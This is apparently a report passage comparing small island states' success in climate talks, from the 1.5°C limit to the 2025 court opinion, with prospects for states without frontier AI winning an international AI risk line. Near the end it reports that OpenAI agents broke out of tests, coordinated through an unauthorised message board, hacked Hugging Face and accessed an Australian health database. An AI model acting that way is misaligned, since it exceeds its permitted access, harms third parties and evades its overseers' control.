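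Betzold's next source is the opponent, where the weaker side tries to show that the stronger side would gain from the same result. *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, 2012) cites earlier research which found that AOSIS did this by stressing that climate change would harm every country, and that this helped it form alliances with the European Union and the more ambitious developing countries.

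The last source is third parties, such as scientists, campaign groups and the press. The Potsdam Institute's study of 2°C gave AOSIS the evidence for its 2008 demand, and Bill Hare worked for St Lucia in Paris. Fry was an Australian-born former Greenpeace activist whom Tuvalu had brought into its delegation. Betzold and colleagues observe that the most active AOSIS members tended to be those that invited skilled outsiders to join them.

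A serious rival explanation comes from Genovese (2020), who argues in *Weak States at Global Climate Negotiations* that weak states get their influence from the moral authority strong states give them, rather than from coordinating around a shared concern. Strong states grant this authority when other countries' vulnerability becomes part of a domestic debate about global justice, which puts their leaders under pressure to concede some power. Both explanations fit Paris, because the islands were well organised and the French and other European governments wanted to be seen helping them. But they lead to different advice on AI. If Betzold is right, states without frontier AI should work on their coalition and their experts. If Genovese is right, much will depend on whether American and Chinese leaders feel any pressure at home over harm to foreigners, which a coalition of small states can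 influence only indirectly.

### What AOSIS won and what other governments refused

The 1.5°C limit was one of several successes for small island states. AOSIS was two years old when governments adopted the UNFCCC, which puts small island countries first in its list of countries with special needs. The islands also gained their own seat on the Bureau, the committee that helps run the climate conferences, where until then only the UN's five regional groups had seats. The islands later gained seats on other bodies, including the board of the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries.

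The AOSIS draft protocol of 1994 shows the value of acting early, since the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had the same basic design, a binding cut in industrialised countries' emissions by a fixed date. But Kyoto required an average cut of only about 5% in a group of six gases over 2008 to 2012, much less than the 20% AOSIS had proposed, and the United States never ratified it.

Persistence mattered more for loss and damage, the term in climate talks for harm that countries can't avoid or adapt to. Rich countries resisted the subject for decades because it raised the question of who should pay. At Warsaw in 2013, governments set up a mechanism to study it, and they later gave it its own article in the Paris Agreement. At COP27 in 2022 they agreed to create a fund. *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law* (Toussaint, 2023) traces the idea to AOSIS proposals in the early 1990s,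 so the islands waited about thirty years for the agreement to create a fund.

The most recent success came outside the climate talks. On 24 September 2026, the UN General Assembly approved its first declaration on sea-level rise, which is meant to replace scattered projects with coordinated and properly funded action, as McDermott (2026), in *In their words*, reported. How much of this was the islands' doing is hard to judge, since large coastal countries such as Bangladesh and Ghana also called for climate action that week. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained in the same debate that climate change had vanished that year from the discussions of the G7 and G20, where the largest emitters meet. (Vanuatu had earlier led the campaign that took climate change to the World Court.)

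People who cite this record tend to leave out what the islands were refused. Carnegie Council's *Changing the Tide for Small Island Nations* reports that Tuvalu walked out of the Copenhagen talks when China, India and other large developing countries would not consider its proposal. AOSIS also wanted developed countries to cut their emissions by at least 40% by 2020, and the Maldives wanted 45%. At Durban in 2011 the islands achieved many of their aims on money and technology, but Betzold and colleagues quote a judgment that the outcome on emissions fell "well short" of what they needed.

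Ourbak and Magnan count three main demands that AOSIS made in Paris: recognition of the islands' special circumstances, an ambitious binding agreement with a limit below 1.5°C, and a place for loss and damage. AOSIS got something on each, but it did not get the special access it wanted to grants for adapting to climate change, and the conference excluded any liability for loss and damage. Fry called the agreement "a good outcome, albeit not a great one".

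| Demand | When AOSIS made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition and a seat on the Bureau | Early 1990s | Won both, and later seats on other bodies |
| Fund for loss and damage | Early 1990s | Own article in 2015, without liability; fund agreed in 2022 |
| Rich countries' carbon dioxide 20% below 1990 levels by 2005 | 1994 | Kyoto set about 5%, for 2008–2012 |
| Limit of 1.5°C | 2008 | Refused in Copenhagen; an aim in the Paris Agreement |
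| Cut of at least 40% by developed countries by 2020 | Before Copenhagen | Refused |
| Special access to grants for adaptation | 2015 | Refused |

AOSIS did best when it asked for status, a procedure or a stated aim, and worst when it asked for specific emissions cuts by a set date. The loss and damage fund is a partial exception because it involves money, but contributions to it are voluntary. The rule for bringing the Paris Agreement into force illustrates the difference. It required ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of global emissions. Fiji ratified first and several other islands followed within days, which added to the number of parties and put moral pressure on the rest, but the islands could do almost nothing to meet the emissions threshold. Small states would face the same problem with a frontier AI treaty that had a similar rule, because even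 if many of them ratified it, it could not take effect without the countries where the models are built.

Case studies of AOSIS can't show how often weak states succeed, because scholars chose the case for its surprising success. Floriánová acknowledges that hers is an extreme case. Some of the warmest praise also comes from participants, including former AOSIS negotiators who called the UNFCCC a "singular triumph" for the alliance.

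Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, avoided the problem by comparing many countries, successful or not. He interviewed delegates between September 2009 and August 2010, recorded their positions on eight issues, and measured how far each position was from the result at Cancún, giving more weight to the issues that mattered most to each country. Countries more vulnerable to climate change did better, as did those with larger economies, while countries with a high share of global emissions did worse. These results favour the view, especially since vulnerable countries could plausibly have done worse, because a country that badly needs an agreement may accept a poor one. But Weiler measured success at a single point, and he warns that a later treaty might give different results.

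Weiler also found that countries with extreme positions did worse. LSE's *The latest UN climate change conference in Warsaw* (2013) reports instead that vulnerable countries gain from taking extreme positions on the issues they care about most, because these pull the outcome towards them. The disagreement may come partly from how Weiler measured success. A country that asks for far more than anyone else will usually end up far from the final text, even if its demand moved the text a long way. AOSIS went to Paris asking for "well below 1.5 degrees" and got a softer aim. That is a large gap by Weiler's measure, but the 2°C limit of Cancún would have been even further from what AOSIS wanted.

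### Singapore's proposal for a convention on AI

On 26 September 2026, two days after the sea-level declaration, Singapore, an AOSIS member, proposed something similar to the climate treaty for AI. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) explains that such a convention could set out principles and create institutions, as the UNFCCC does for climate change. Balakrishnan knew the UNFCCC well, and Ourbak and Magnan name him among the ministers from AOSIS countries who played important roles before and during the Paris conference.

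He worried about people losing control of autonomous systems, rogue actors using AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. Because these risks cross borders, he argued, countries need rules that everyone understands the same way, like traffic lights. He asked for rigorous testing before systems go into use, "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do" and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He said a new institution might be needed to set standards, modelled on the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the world's communications networks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency. He added that any lasting arrangement would have to give every state a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models, wealth or large armed forces.

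A framework convention would suit states without frontier AI because it would give them a forum in which to keep asking for a strict line on AI risk. The UNFCCC contained no temperature limit in 1992, but it gave small states a seat, a regular meeting and a decision rule under which others needed their consent, and they used all of these to argue for 1.5°C. On this reasoning, creating a similar forum for AI matters more than winning a strict line at once. The drawback is time, since 23 years passed between the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement.

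Balakrishnan did not ask for the strictest possible limit, a halt to AI development. He said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that he had earlier told an audience at the Asia Society in New York that he did not believe in halting AI development, or even in "just putting the brakes on AI". He cited the climate and law of the sea treaties as difficult negotiations that had been worth the trouble.

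AOSIS took the opposite approach in 2008, when it demanded a limit that most big emitters considered unrealistic. Weiler's findings support moderation like Singapore's, but the LSE findings support the islands' bolder approach. Balakrishnan argued that rules would give countries the confidence to "move faster and more effectively", an example of what Betzold calls borrowing from the opponent. This argument may appeal to governments that want to build AI quickly, but it gives up in advance a demand that a bolder coalition could later have traded for something.

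Singapore's position explains some of this caution. It is rich and technically strong, but Balakrishnan said that Southeast Asia was unlikely to compete in developing frontier models and could instead excel at using them. He said Singapore's priorities were access to the technology, open supply chains and using AI across the economy. Singapore therefore has something to lose from a strict AI risk line as well as from a catastrophe, whereas Tuvalu had very little to lose from emissions cuts in other countries.

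Singapore had mixed interests in the climate talks too. It has a large harbour, and at a meeting in Bangkok in October 2009 it joined countries outside AOSIS in proposing that the UN's aviation and shipping agencies take the lead on emissions from planes and ships. Tuvalu and Micronesia wanted the UNFCCC to guide the rules on these emissions. AOSIS survived such disagreements, according to Betzold and colleagues, but Singapore's membership did not give it the same interests as a low-lying atoll.

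Singapore can't claim, as Tuvalu could, to be an almost blameless victim with nothing to gain from the dangerous activity, which weakens the parallel. But it can pay for experts and diplomats that most small states can't afford, and Weiler found that economic size helps in bargaining. Its nearest counterpart in the history of the 1.5°C limit is probably Norway, a rich oil exporter that helped pay for the meetings behind the High Ambition Coalition. Norway also co-led, with Finland, the joint statement on frontier AI that Singapore signed in the same week.

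Norway's efforts worked in 2015 because many poorer and more vulnerable countries joined, but few such countries were among the first to sign the joint statement on AI. Singapore does have a network it could use, the Forum of Small States. In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, a speech on AI governance, Singapore's digital development minister recalled that the country convenes the forum, which has about 108 members (Teo, 2026). That is more than half of the UN's membership, but belonging to the forum doesn't commit a government to any of Singapore's positions.

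Researchers disagree about whether the islands' methods work on other subjects. Floriánová concludes that AOSIS's power is "issue-specific" and should not be generalised to other institutions or matters, because it comes from the islands' exposure to climate change. Ourbak and Magnan, however, expect the islands to lead on other international issues. Their examples are the Marshall Islands, which was the first country to ratify an amendment to the ozone treaty, and Fiji, which presided over a UN conference on the oceans. Both examples are environmental, so they are weak evidence about AI.

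If Floriánová is right, small states would again have to borrow their power, this time from new sources. Some are available, since prominent AI researchers already warn of catastrophe and several European governments want international oversight. But small states do not yet have a specific demand on AI. By 2009 the islands had one on climate, with the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Balakrishnan called for clear limits on AI but did not propose a specific one.

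## The view that the major emitters conceded a number and little else

Winning a specific demand may achieve less than it appears to. On the sceptical reading of Paris, the major emitters let 1.5°C into the treaty because it required very little of them. They still chose their own emissions cuts and made no promise to pay for the damage. In return for accepting the number, they got help from some of the governments that attract the most sympathy in securing an agreement they wanted anyway. If states without frontier AI obtained a strict AI risk line on similar terms, developers could carry on much as before.

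### What the Agreement requires

The temperature aims in Article 2 apply to the parties as a group, so no government breaks the treaty just because the world warms by more than 1.5°C. Article 4 sets out the duties of individual states, most of which are procedural. Each party "shall" submit a national plan every five years and take measures at home "with the aim of achieving" it. Each plan should go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", but the Agreement has no formula for determining that. A government that misses its own target faces no penalty, because the compliance committee must be "non-punitive". A government can also leave the Agreement, as the United States did for the second time in January 2026.

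The parties knew in Paris that their plans did not match the limit. In the decision that adopted the Agreement, published in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), they noted "with concern" that the first plans would lead to global emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, while staying below 2°C would require 40 billion. They had no figure for 1.5°C, so they left that level "to be identified" in a special report they requested from the IPCC. Estimates of warming under the plans ran from 2.7°C, the figure most people used in Paris, to 3°C or slightly more, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected. No major emitter rewrote its plan when 1.5°C went into the text, which is probably the sceptics' best evidence.

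The islands did get an article on loss and damage, Article 8. But in paragraph 51 of the same decision, the parties agreed that it "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". A country that loses land to the sea therefore can't use Article 8 to demand payment from the countries that caused most of the warming. The exclusion covers only that article and doesn't affect claims under other international law. Nauru, Tuvalu and several other islands formally declared this when they joined the Agreement.

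### What the United States and the European Union gained

The liability exclusion was the clearest American gain. In Brun's account of the last days, the United States accepted 1.5°C as an aspiration in return for it. *Reading Between the Red Lines* (Burkett 2016) describes a slightly different exchange. The islands and the LDCs would not accept an agreement without a separate provision on loss and damage, which became Article 8, and the United States would not accept one that opened any path to liability. Both sides more or less got their way. Negotiators were settling several disputes at once by then, so the United States may have conceded both Article 8 and the temperature limit in return for the exclusion.

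The United States also needed a treaty without new binding emissions targets, because those would have required a Senate vote that President Obama would have lost. On the last afternoon, American lawyers noticed that the final text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide cuts, and told the French they could not accept it. The UNFCCC secretariat then read out a list of technical corrections. One of them changed "shall" to "should", so the treaty kept the islands' 1.5°C figure but lost the one word that might have bound the largest historical emitter to make cuts.

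The European Union's gains are harder to document. It had been a bystander in the final bargaining at Copenhagen, where the United States settled the accord with China, India, Brazil and South Africa. In Paris it belonged to the High Ambition Coalition, a group of about a hundred countries. Both the EU and the United States wanted large developing countries to report on their emissions and review their plans under the same system as rich ones. China and India could dismiss this as pressure from the countries that had caused the problem, but refusing was more awkward when the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands was asking too. The coalition therefore weakened the division between rich and poor countries that had protected China and India from such demands.

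The Americans and Europeans may still have been sincere. The EU had been holding meetings with vulnerable countries since 2011, well before anyone could have planned the final bargain, and governments often act for several reasons. The sceptical view is only that the major emitters conceded little, which is hard to dispute, at least for December 2015.

### What the number changed after 2015

Defenders of the limit reply that it later came to demand more of the major emitters, first because of new science. Before Paris, researchers had studied 2°C far more than 1.5°C, and the invitation to the IPCC gave them a reason and a deadline to fill the gap. In its special report of October 2018, the IPCC found that the extra half degree would do much more harm. Warm-water coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. The report also supplied the missing emissions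 figures. To stay at about 1.5°C, the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, which means removing as much carbon dioxide from the air as people still emit. Staying below 2°C would require a cut of about 25% by 2030 and net zero around 2070.

Two months later, at COP24 in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and wanted to "note" it instead. These four big oil producers spent a night arguing over the wording, which suggests that the number was not as harmless as sceptics believe.

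National targets changed next. Cause and effect are clearest in the United Kingdom, where the law had required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050, a target based on roughly 2°C of warming. A week after the IPCC published its report, British ministers asked their official advisers whether the target was still strict enough. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June 2019. The EU adopted the same date that December. China promised in 2020 to reach carbon neutrality before 2060, and India promised in 2021 to reach net zero by 2070. By then, governments responsible for most of the world's emissions had a target of this kind.

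It is less clear how much of this is due to the 1.5°C limit, because 2°C also requires net zero eventually, and Article 4 already called for a balance between emissions and removals. The stricter limit brought the global net-zero date forward by about twenty years. It can fairly be credited with the popularity of 2050 as a target, but hardly with India's choice of 2070.

### The court's opinion of July 2025

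The limit's legal standing improved most on 23 July 2025, when the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, answered questions from the General Assembly about what states owe one another on climate change. The judges acknowledged that the Paris Agreement made "well below 2°C" the goal and 1.5°C an additional effort, but unanimously concluded that 1.5°C had become the "agreed primary temperature goal". They reasoned that the parties had resolved in Glasgow in 2021 to pursue the lower limit and had repeated this in Dubai in 2023. Under the law of treaties, later agreements of this kind can settle how to read the original text, so these decisions changed the meaning of Article 2 although its wording stayed the same.

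Several states had argued that each government alone decides what its national plan contains. The judges disagreed and held that a government does not meet its duty just by submitting a plan, because the content matters too. In their formal conclusions, they added that the plans, taken together, must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They called many of the duties under the Agreement "obligations of conduct", which a state breaks by failing to use its best efforts and all the means it has. A government that does everything it can and still falls short has not broken the law.

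IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* summarises this as a finding that the 1.5°C target is legally binding. That is right in one sense but easy to misread, because the judges described reaching the temperature goal as an obligation on the parties as a whole. The world's failure to reach it would not by itself put any particular country in breach. Each country's duty is to make enough effort, and a later court would have to decide how much is enough.

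The opinion also weakened what the United States had won in paragraph 51. Some high-emitting countries had told the court that the climate treaties alone determine states' duties and the consequences of breaking them. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), the court rejected this argument and also applied the general law on harm between states. It concluded that those harmed by climate change may be entitled to "reparations", according to Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere's *ICJ* (2025). A country could therefore seek reparations under general international law even though it cannot seek them under Article 8.

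It would still need a court that could hear the case. The opinion is advisory, so it binds nobody, and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general authority to decide disputes against it. Domestic courts can do more. In 2021, a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut the emissions linked to its business by 45% by 2030, a figure taken from research on 1.5°C. An appeal court threw out the percentage in November 2024, although it agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, and the campaigners took the case to the Supreme Court. Shell was therefore under a court order with a target based on the 1.5°C limit for three and a half years, which is more than a sceptic would have predicted in 2015.

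### Projected warming since 2015

If the limit has changed what governments do, the effect should eventually appear in forecasts of warming, and these have fallen. Climate Action Tracker, a project that Bill Hare's organisation helps run, compares governments' actions with the Paris goals. In late 2015 it expected about 3.6°C of warming by 2100 under the policies then in force. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts the figure at 2.7°C. The table also includes UNEP's estimates. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). Those for October 2026 come from Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, and Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

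| Estimate of warming by 2100 | Under current policies | If governments carry out their national plans |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, 2015 | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | Up to 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, October 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

The figures in the first column have fallen by almost a degree since 2015, while those in the second have hardly changed. Governments are now largely keeping the promises they made in Paris, but they haven't promised much more for the next ten years. Their long-term targets are more ambitious. Climate Action Tracker estimates that warming in 2100 would be 1.9°C if every government also kept its net-zero promise. The limit's influence is easiest to see in these net-zero promises, most of which are due after the people who made them will have left office.

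Hare credits the treaty, saying in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* that it "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". In 2025, UNEP called its role "pivotal", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. Both were speaking of the Agreement as a whole. A treaty that mentioned only 2°C would have had the same national plans and five-year cycle, and nobody knows how much worse it would have done.

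Cheap technology is an obvious rival explanation. According to the UNEP summary reposted by Desdemona Despair, solar and wind power have outpaced "even the most optimistic forecasts" since the Agreement. Much of the fall in their price came from German subsidies and Chinese factories that were in place before 2015. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, so technology doesn't explain everything. But governments had many reasons for those policies, including cleaner air and less dependence on imported fuel.

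Some of the improvement also comes from how it is measured. UNEP's projections fell by 0.3°C between 2024 and 2025, but PBL notes that changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of that. People sometimes overstate the progress by comparing today's forecasts with the 5°C that scientists thought possible before Paris, which was the upper end of the range and not what most of them expected.

No major emitter was on course even for 2°C, so either limit required them all to cut emissions faster. The two limits would have led to different policies only in a country already doing enough to meet 2°C. If the 1.5°C limit had been driving policy, the forecasts would probably have improved most after Glasgow, when governments began to stress it. Climate Action Tracker finds instead that progress has essentially stalled for five years.

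Emissions give the sceptics more support. UNEP puts them at 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, already above the 55 billion forecast for 2030 that the parties noted with concern in Paris. The two figures may not have been calculated the same way, and the newer one has a margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes. But growth has slowed, from 1.7% a year before the Agreement to 0.8% a year since. Over the past decade, emissions fell in 63 countries and rose in 124.

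### The overshoot report

On 2 September 2026, UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*, which accepts that the world will exceed 1.5°C. Overshoot is a period in which warming exceeds a limit before falling back below it. UNEP expects the long-term average to pass 1.5°C "within the next few years", according to PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit*. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* describes two studies from February 2025 which found that the world had probably already entered the twenty-year period whose average will be above the limit.

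Warming is now about 1.4°C, as Argus Media reported from the same UNEP study. In the most optimistic case, if governments carry out all their plans and net-zero targets, it would peak at 1.8°C. Other scenarios in the report go above 2°C, according to Eco-Business' *UNEP*. In October UNEP gave a slightly better best case, a two-in-three chance of keeping the peak to 1.7–1.8°C, but this assumes that strict cuts had started in 2025. Even then, the chance of getting back to 1.5°C by 2100 would be only about one in two. Getting back would also require removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, about eight years of emissions at today's rate, and storing it permanently, which UNEP is not sure is possible.

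Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the September report did not need governments' line-by-line approval. Peter Thorne, an Irish climate scientist, said in The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) that this made it more "unfiltered" than usual, although its science was not radically new. Supporters of the 1.5°C limit also criticised the report. Hare's organisation, Climate Analytics, complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that UNEP had barely mentioned ending the use of fossil fuels.

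AOSIS replied on the day of publication. In *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), it insisted that the 1.5°C goal is not arbitrary and that governments cannot "walk away from" it, citing the court's opinion. The alliance wants governments to keep any overshoot small and short, and to return below 1.5°C as fast as possible. It called 1.5°C the limit that countries had "committed to pursue", which goes no further than Article 2. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr, was blunter, saying in Changemakr's *A landmark UN report says the world will overshoot* (2026) that "calls for greater ambition are no longer enough".

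The islands have a reasonable point that a limit is still useful when it is being exceeded, because people can use it to measure by how much, as they can with a speed limit. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, similarly said that 1.5°C was still the goal but that the world would now approach it from above. Sceptics can accept all this and reply that a limit no country has to obey, and nobody enforces, is mainly a way to measure the overshoot.

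### COP31

The latest climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, gave governments a chance to respond. Turkey and Australia shared the presidency, and an Australian minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations. Australia had opposed the islands over 1.5°C in both 2009 and 2015. The conference ended two days late, on 22 November 2026. It was the longest in the history of the talks and adopted no overall political agreement.

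The presidency had drafted one and called it the Antalya Pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, and that the text had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. EcoPortal's *Los estados insulares dan por insuficiente el texto de la COP31* (2026) reports that AOSIS said the text did not guarantee its members' survival. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) instead blames the EU for insisting on a reference to the move away from fossil fuels when many developing countries were willing to accept the pact as it stood. By their account, some members of AOSIS and the LDC group sided with the EU and others opposed it. They write for the Third World Network, which has long been critical of the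 EU, and rely partly on unnamed sources, but Carbon Brief also reports that the EU rejected the text.

Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports the presidency's statement that the parties agreed on 36 agenda items. These included arrangements for a fund that helps poorer countries adapt and a mechanism to support workers as economies change. The parties failed to agree on the two subjects most directly related to 1.5°C. Chatterjee and Kung report that there was no consensus on the programme for faster emissions cuts or on guidance about what national plans should contain, so both go to the next conference. The court had told governments sixteen months earlier that the content of their plans mattered.

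### Harm below the line

Some people who care about the victims of climate change have a different worry, that a threshold can make whatever happens below it look permissible. This worry would remain even if every government obeyed the limit. Islanders who were already suffering at 1°C of warming may be told at 1.4°C that the world is still within the agreed limit. The slogan "1.5 to stay alive" encourages the same mistake because it implies that everyone survives at 1.5°C.

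This objection is weaker in law than in politics. The court noted that even 1.5°C of warming is not considered safe, according to IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*. It also held that states have a general duty, alongside the treaties, to prevent significant harm to the environment. That duty does not begin at a particular temperature, so a polluter could not defend itself simply by showing that warming was still below the limit. In politics, however, one number is easier to remember than a duty of care, and governments for years treated 2°C as if it were the start of the danger.

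AI risk lines would have the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. A treaty that banned AI help with weapons capable of killing thousands could give the impression that countries had accepted the risk of smaller attacks. States without frontier AI would need the text to say that staying under the line does not excuse anyone. The islands' experience suggests that they should add this wording before anyone offers them a liability exclusion.

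### What this view predicts for AI

A sceptic would expect an AI agreement to resemble Article 2. Governments would declare that AI must never cause a catastrophe, perhaps with a stricter threshold than companies now use, and promise to "pursue efforts" to stay within it. Each state would then decide what to require of its own developers, so the agreement itself would not oblige any developer to meet the threshold. The United States and China would accept the strict wording in return for an assurance that they would owe other countries nothing if something went wrong.

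Part of this has already happened without a treaty. Under the Seoul commitments, each company wrote its own safety framework. Even if governments agreed on an international limit for AI risk, these frameworks could fall as far short of it as national climate plans fall short of 1.5°C.

The climate case also suggests that soft wording would be worth less for AI. A temperature limit can still guide policy after the world has passed it, because emissions cuts reduce the damage at any level and the temperature may one day come down. It is too late to enforce a capability threshold for biological weapons once someone has used a model to make one. The benefits of the 1.5°C limit also came late, with the IPCC's report after three years and the court's opinion after almost ten.

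The most direct evidence against the sceptical view would be a developer delaying or withdrawing a model because it would otherwise have crossed a line that someone else had drawn. An announcement alone would prove little, because companies sometimes hold models back for their own commercial or safety reasons. It would be more convincing if the United States or China made the international line a condition for releasing a model, or if a judge used it to decide whether a company had been careless, as Dutch judges first did with the 1.5°C limit in the Shell case.

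Most governments had begun preparing their 2035 plans before the court delivered its opinion, so those plans are not a fair test of its influence. If the plans due in 2030 are much stricter, and ministers explain them by the duty to aim for 1.5°C, the limit will have affected policy fifteen years after the major emitters agreed to it.

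## The view that AI is too concentrated, fast and contested for the comparison to hold

The Paris Agreement may be a poor guide to AI, however much the islands won in it. Every economy emits greenhouse gases, but only a few companies, in the United States and China, build frontier AI. Their models change much faster than the climate does. The two governments also compete over AI as a source of military and economic power, and neither ever saw cutting emissions in quite that way. If these differences are large enough, states without frontier AI have little to learn from AOSIS.

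### A few companies in two countries

According to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), American companies dominated the rankings of language models in 2024, and most Chinese models lagged well behind. Chinese developers have since come closer, but no third country has caught up. Greenhouse gas emissions are also concentrated, with China, the United States, India and the European Union producing more than half, but the rest comes from nearly two hundred countries, and from millions of power stations, vehicles and farms.

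An industry with so few companies can agree on terms without consulting other countries. On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted American technology leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text is one page long. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

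No foreign government is a party to the accord. Even Americans have had trouble finding out what their government arranges with these companies. Three weeks earlier, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models, and objected that the process was confidential. A country that wants to influence such terms has no draft to amend or meeting to attend, whereas the islands had both in climate negotiations from 1992 onwards.

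Nuclear weapons offer a closer precedent than climate change for this kind of bargain. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which they had largely worked out between themselves. Other countries then obtained some changes, including a stronger promise by the nuclear powers to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The islands later got the same soft verb, "pursue", in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement. If the United States and China ever agree on an AI risk line, other countries may likewise be able to improve the text only after the two powers have fixed its main terms.

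Concentration could also help outsiders, because few companies and governments would have to comply. To keep warming to 1.5°C, nearly every country has to change how it produces electricity, heats buildings and moves goods. An AI risk line would at first require changes from perhaps a dozen companies, and two governments could enforce most of it. Some of those companies are already asking for rules. *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments needed to set safeguards. Amodei asked for an agreement that AI must not build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing. He and Altman also wanted to prevent any one company or country from holding all the power of AI.

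AI companies' requests for rules are useful to states without frontier AI, although companies that ask for rules don't always support the ones they get. These states are also customers the companies want. The United States is promoting exports of its AI, and its delegate told the Security Council that he wanted allies and partners "to share in the benefits". A group of buyers could require safety tests before using a model in hospitals or government offices, and could start without a treaty. A large group might have an effect, though one small country would have little.

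The number of actors who must comply may not stay small. China encourages developers to publish their models openly. Anyone can then download a model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the UN General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and language models, and that France would join the race at the frontier, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several research institutes that states pool computing infrastructure, data and talent in response to the "hyper-concentration of AI capabilities".

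If these efforts succeed, more governments will have a direct say in how frontier AI develops, but any limit will have to cover more developers. While development remains concentrated, a limit is easier to enforce, but outsiders have a harder time getting one adopted.

### Seven years

AOSIS called for a 1.5°C limit in Poznań in December 2008, and the Paris Agreement included the figure seven years later, in December 2015. A seven-year campaign for an AI risk line that ended in late 2026 would have begun in late 2019, when OpenAI had just released the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs but could not stay coherent for long.

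| Time elapsed | The islands' campaign, from December 2008 | OpenAI's systems, from November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | AOSIS calls for 1.5°C | GPT-2 writes short passages of text |
| 1 year | The Copenhagen Accord names 2°C | GPT-3 can also write simple computer code |
| 3 years | Governments agree in Durban to negotiate a new treaty | ChatGPT brings language models to the public |
| 5 years | Governments decide in Warsaw to let countries set their own contributions | o1 works through problems step by step before answering |
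| 7 years | The Paris Agreement includes 1.5°C | Agents break out of their tests and hack another company |

The last entry refers to July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the attack and a disclosure in September by Australia's prime minister that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Australian case shows that a system built in one country can already cause trouble for the government of another, though neither incident was a catastrophe.

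By the autumn of 2026 the leading AI companies were releasing new models every few weeks. If diplomats negotiated at the pace of the climate talks, their rules would cover systems that had been out of use for years. But warming rose by only perhaps two tenths of a degree between Poznań and Paris, and the islands' demand still meant the same thing at the end of the talks.

But diplomacy on AI has sped up too. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in September's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Within another seven weeks, governments and companies produced the US–China arrangement on incidents, the White House Accord and the Paris Call.

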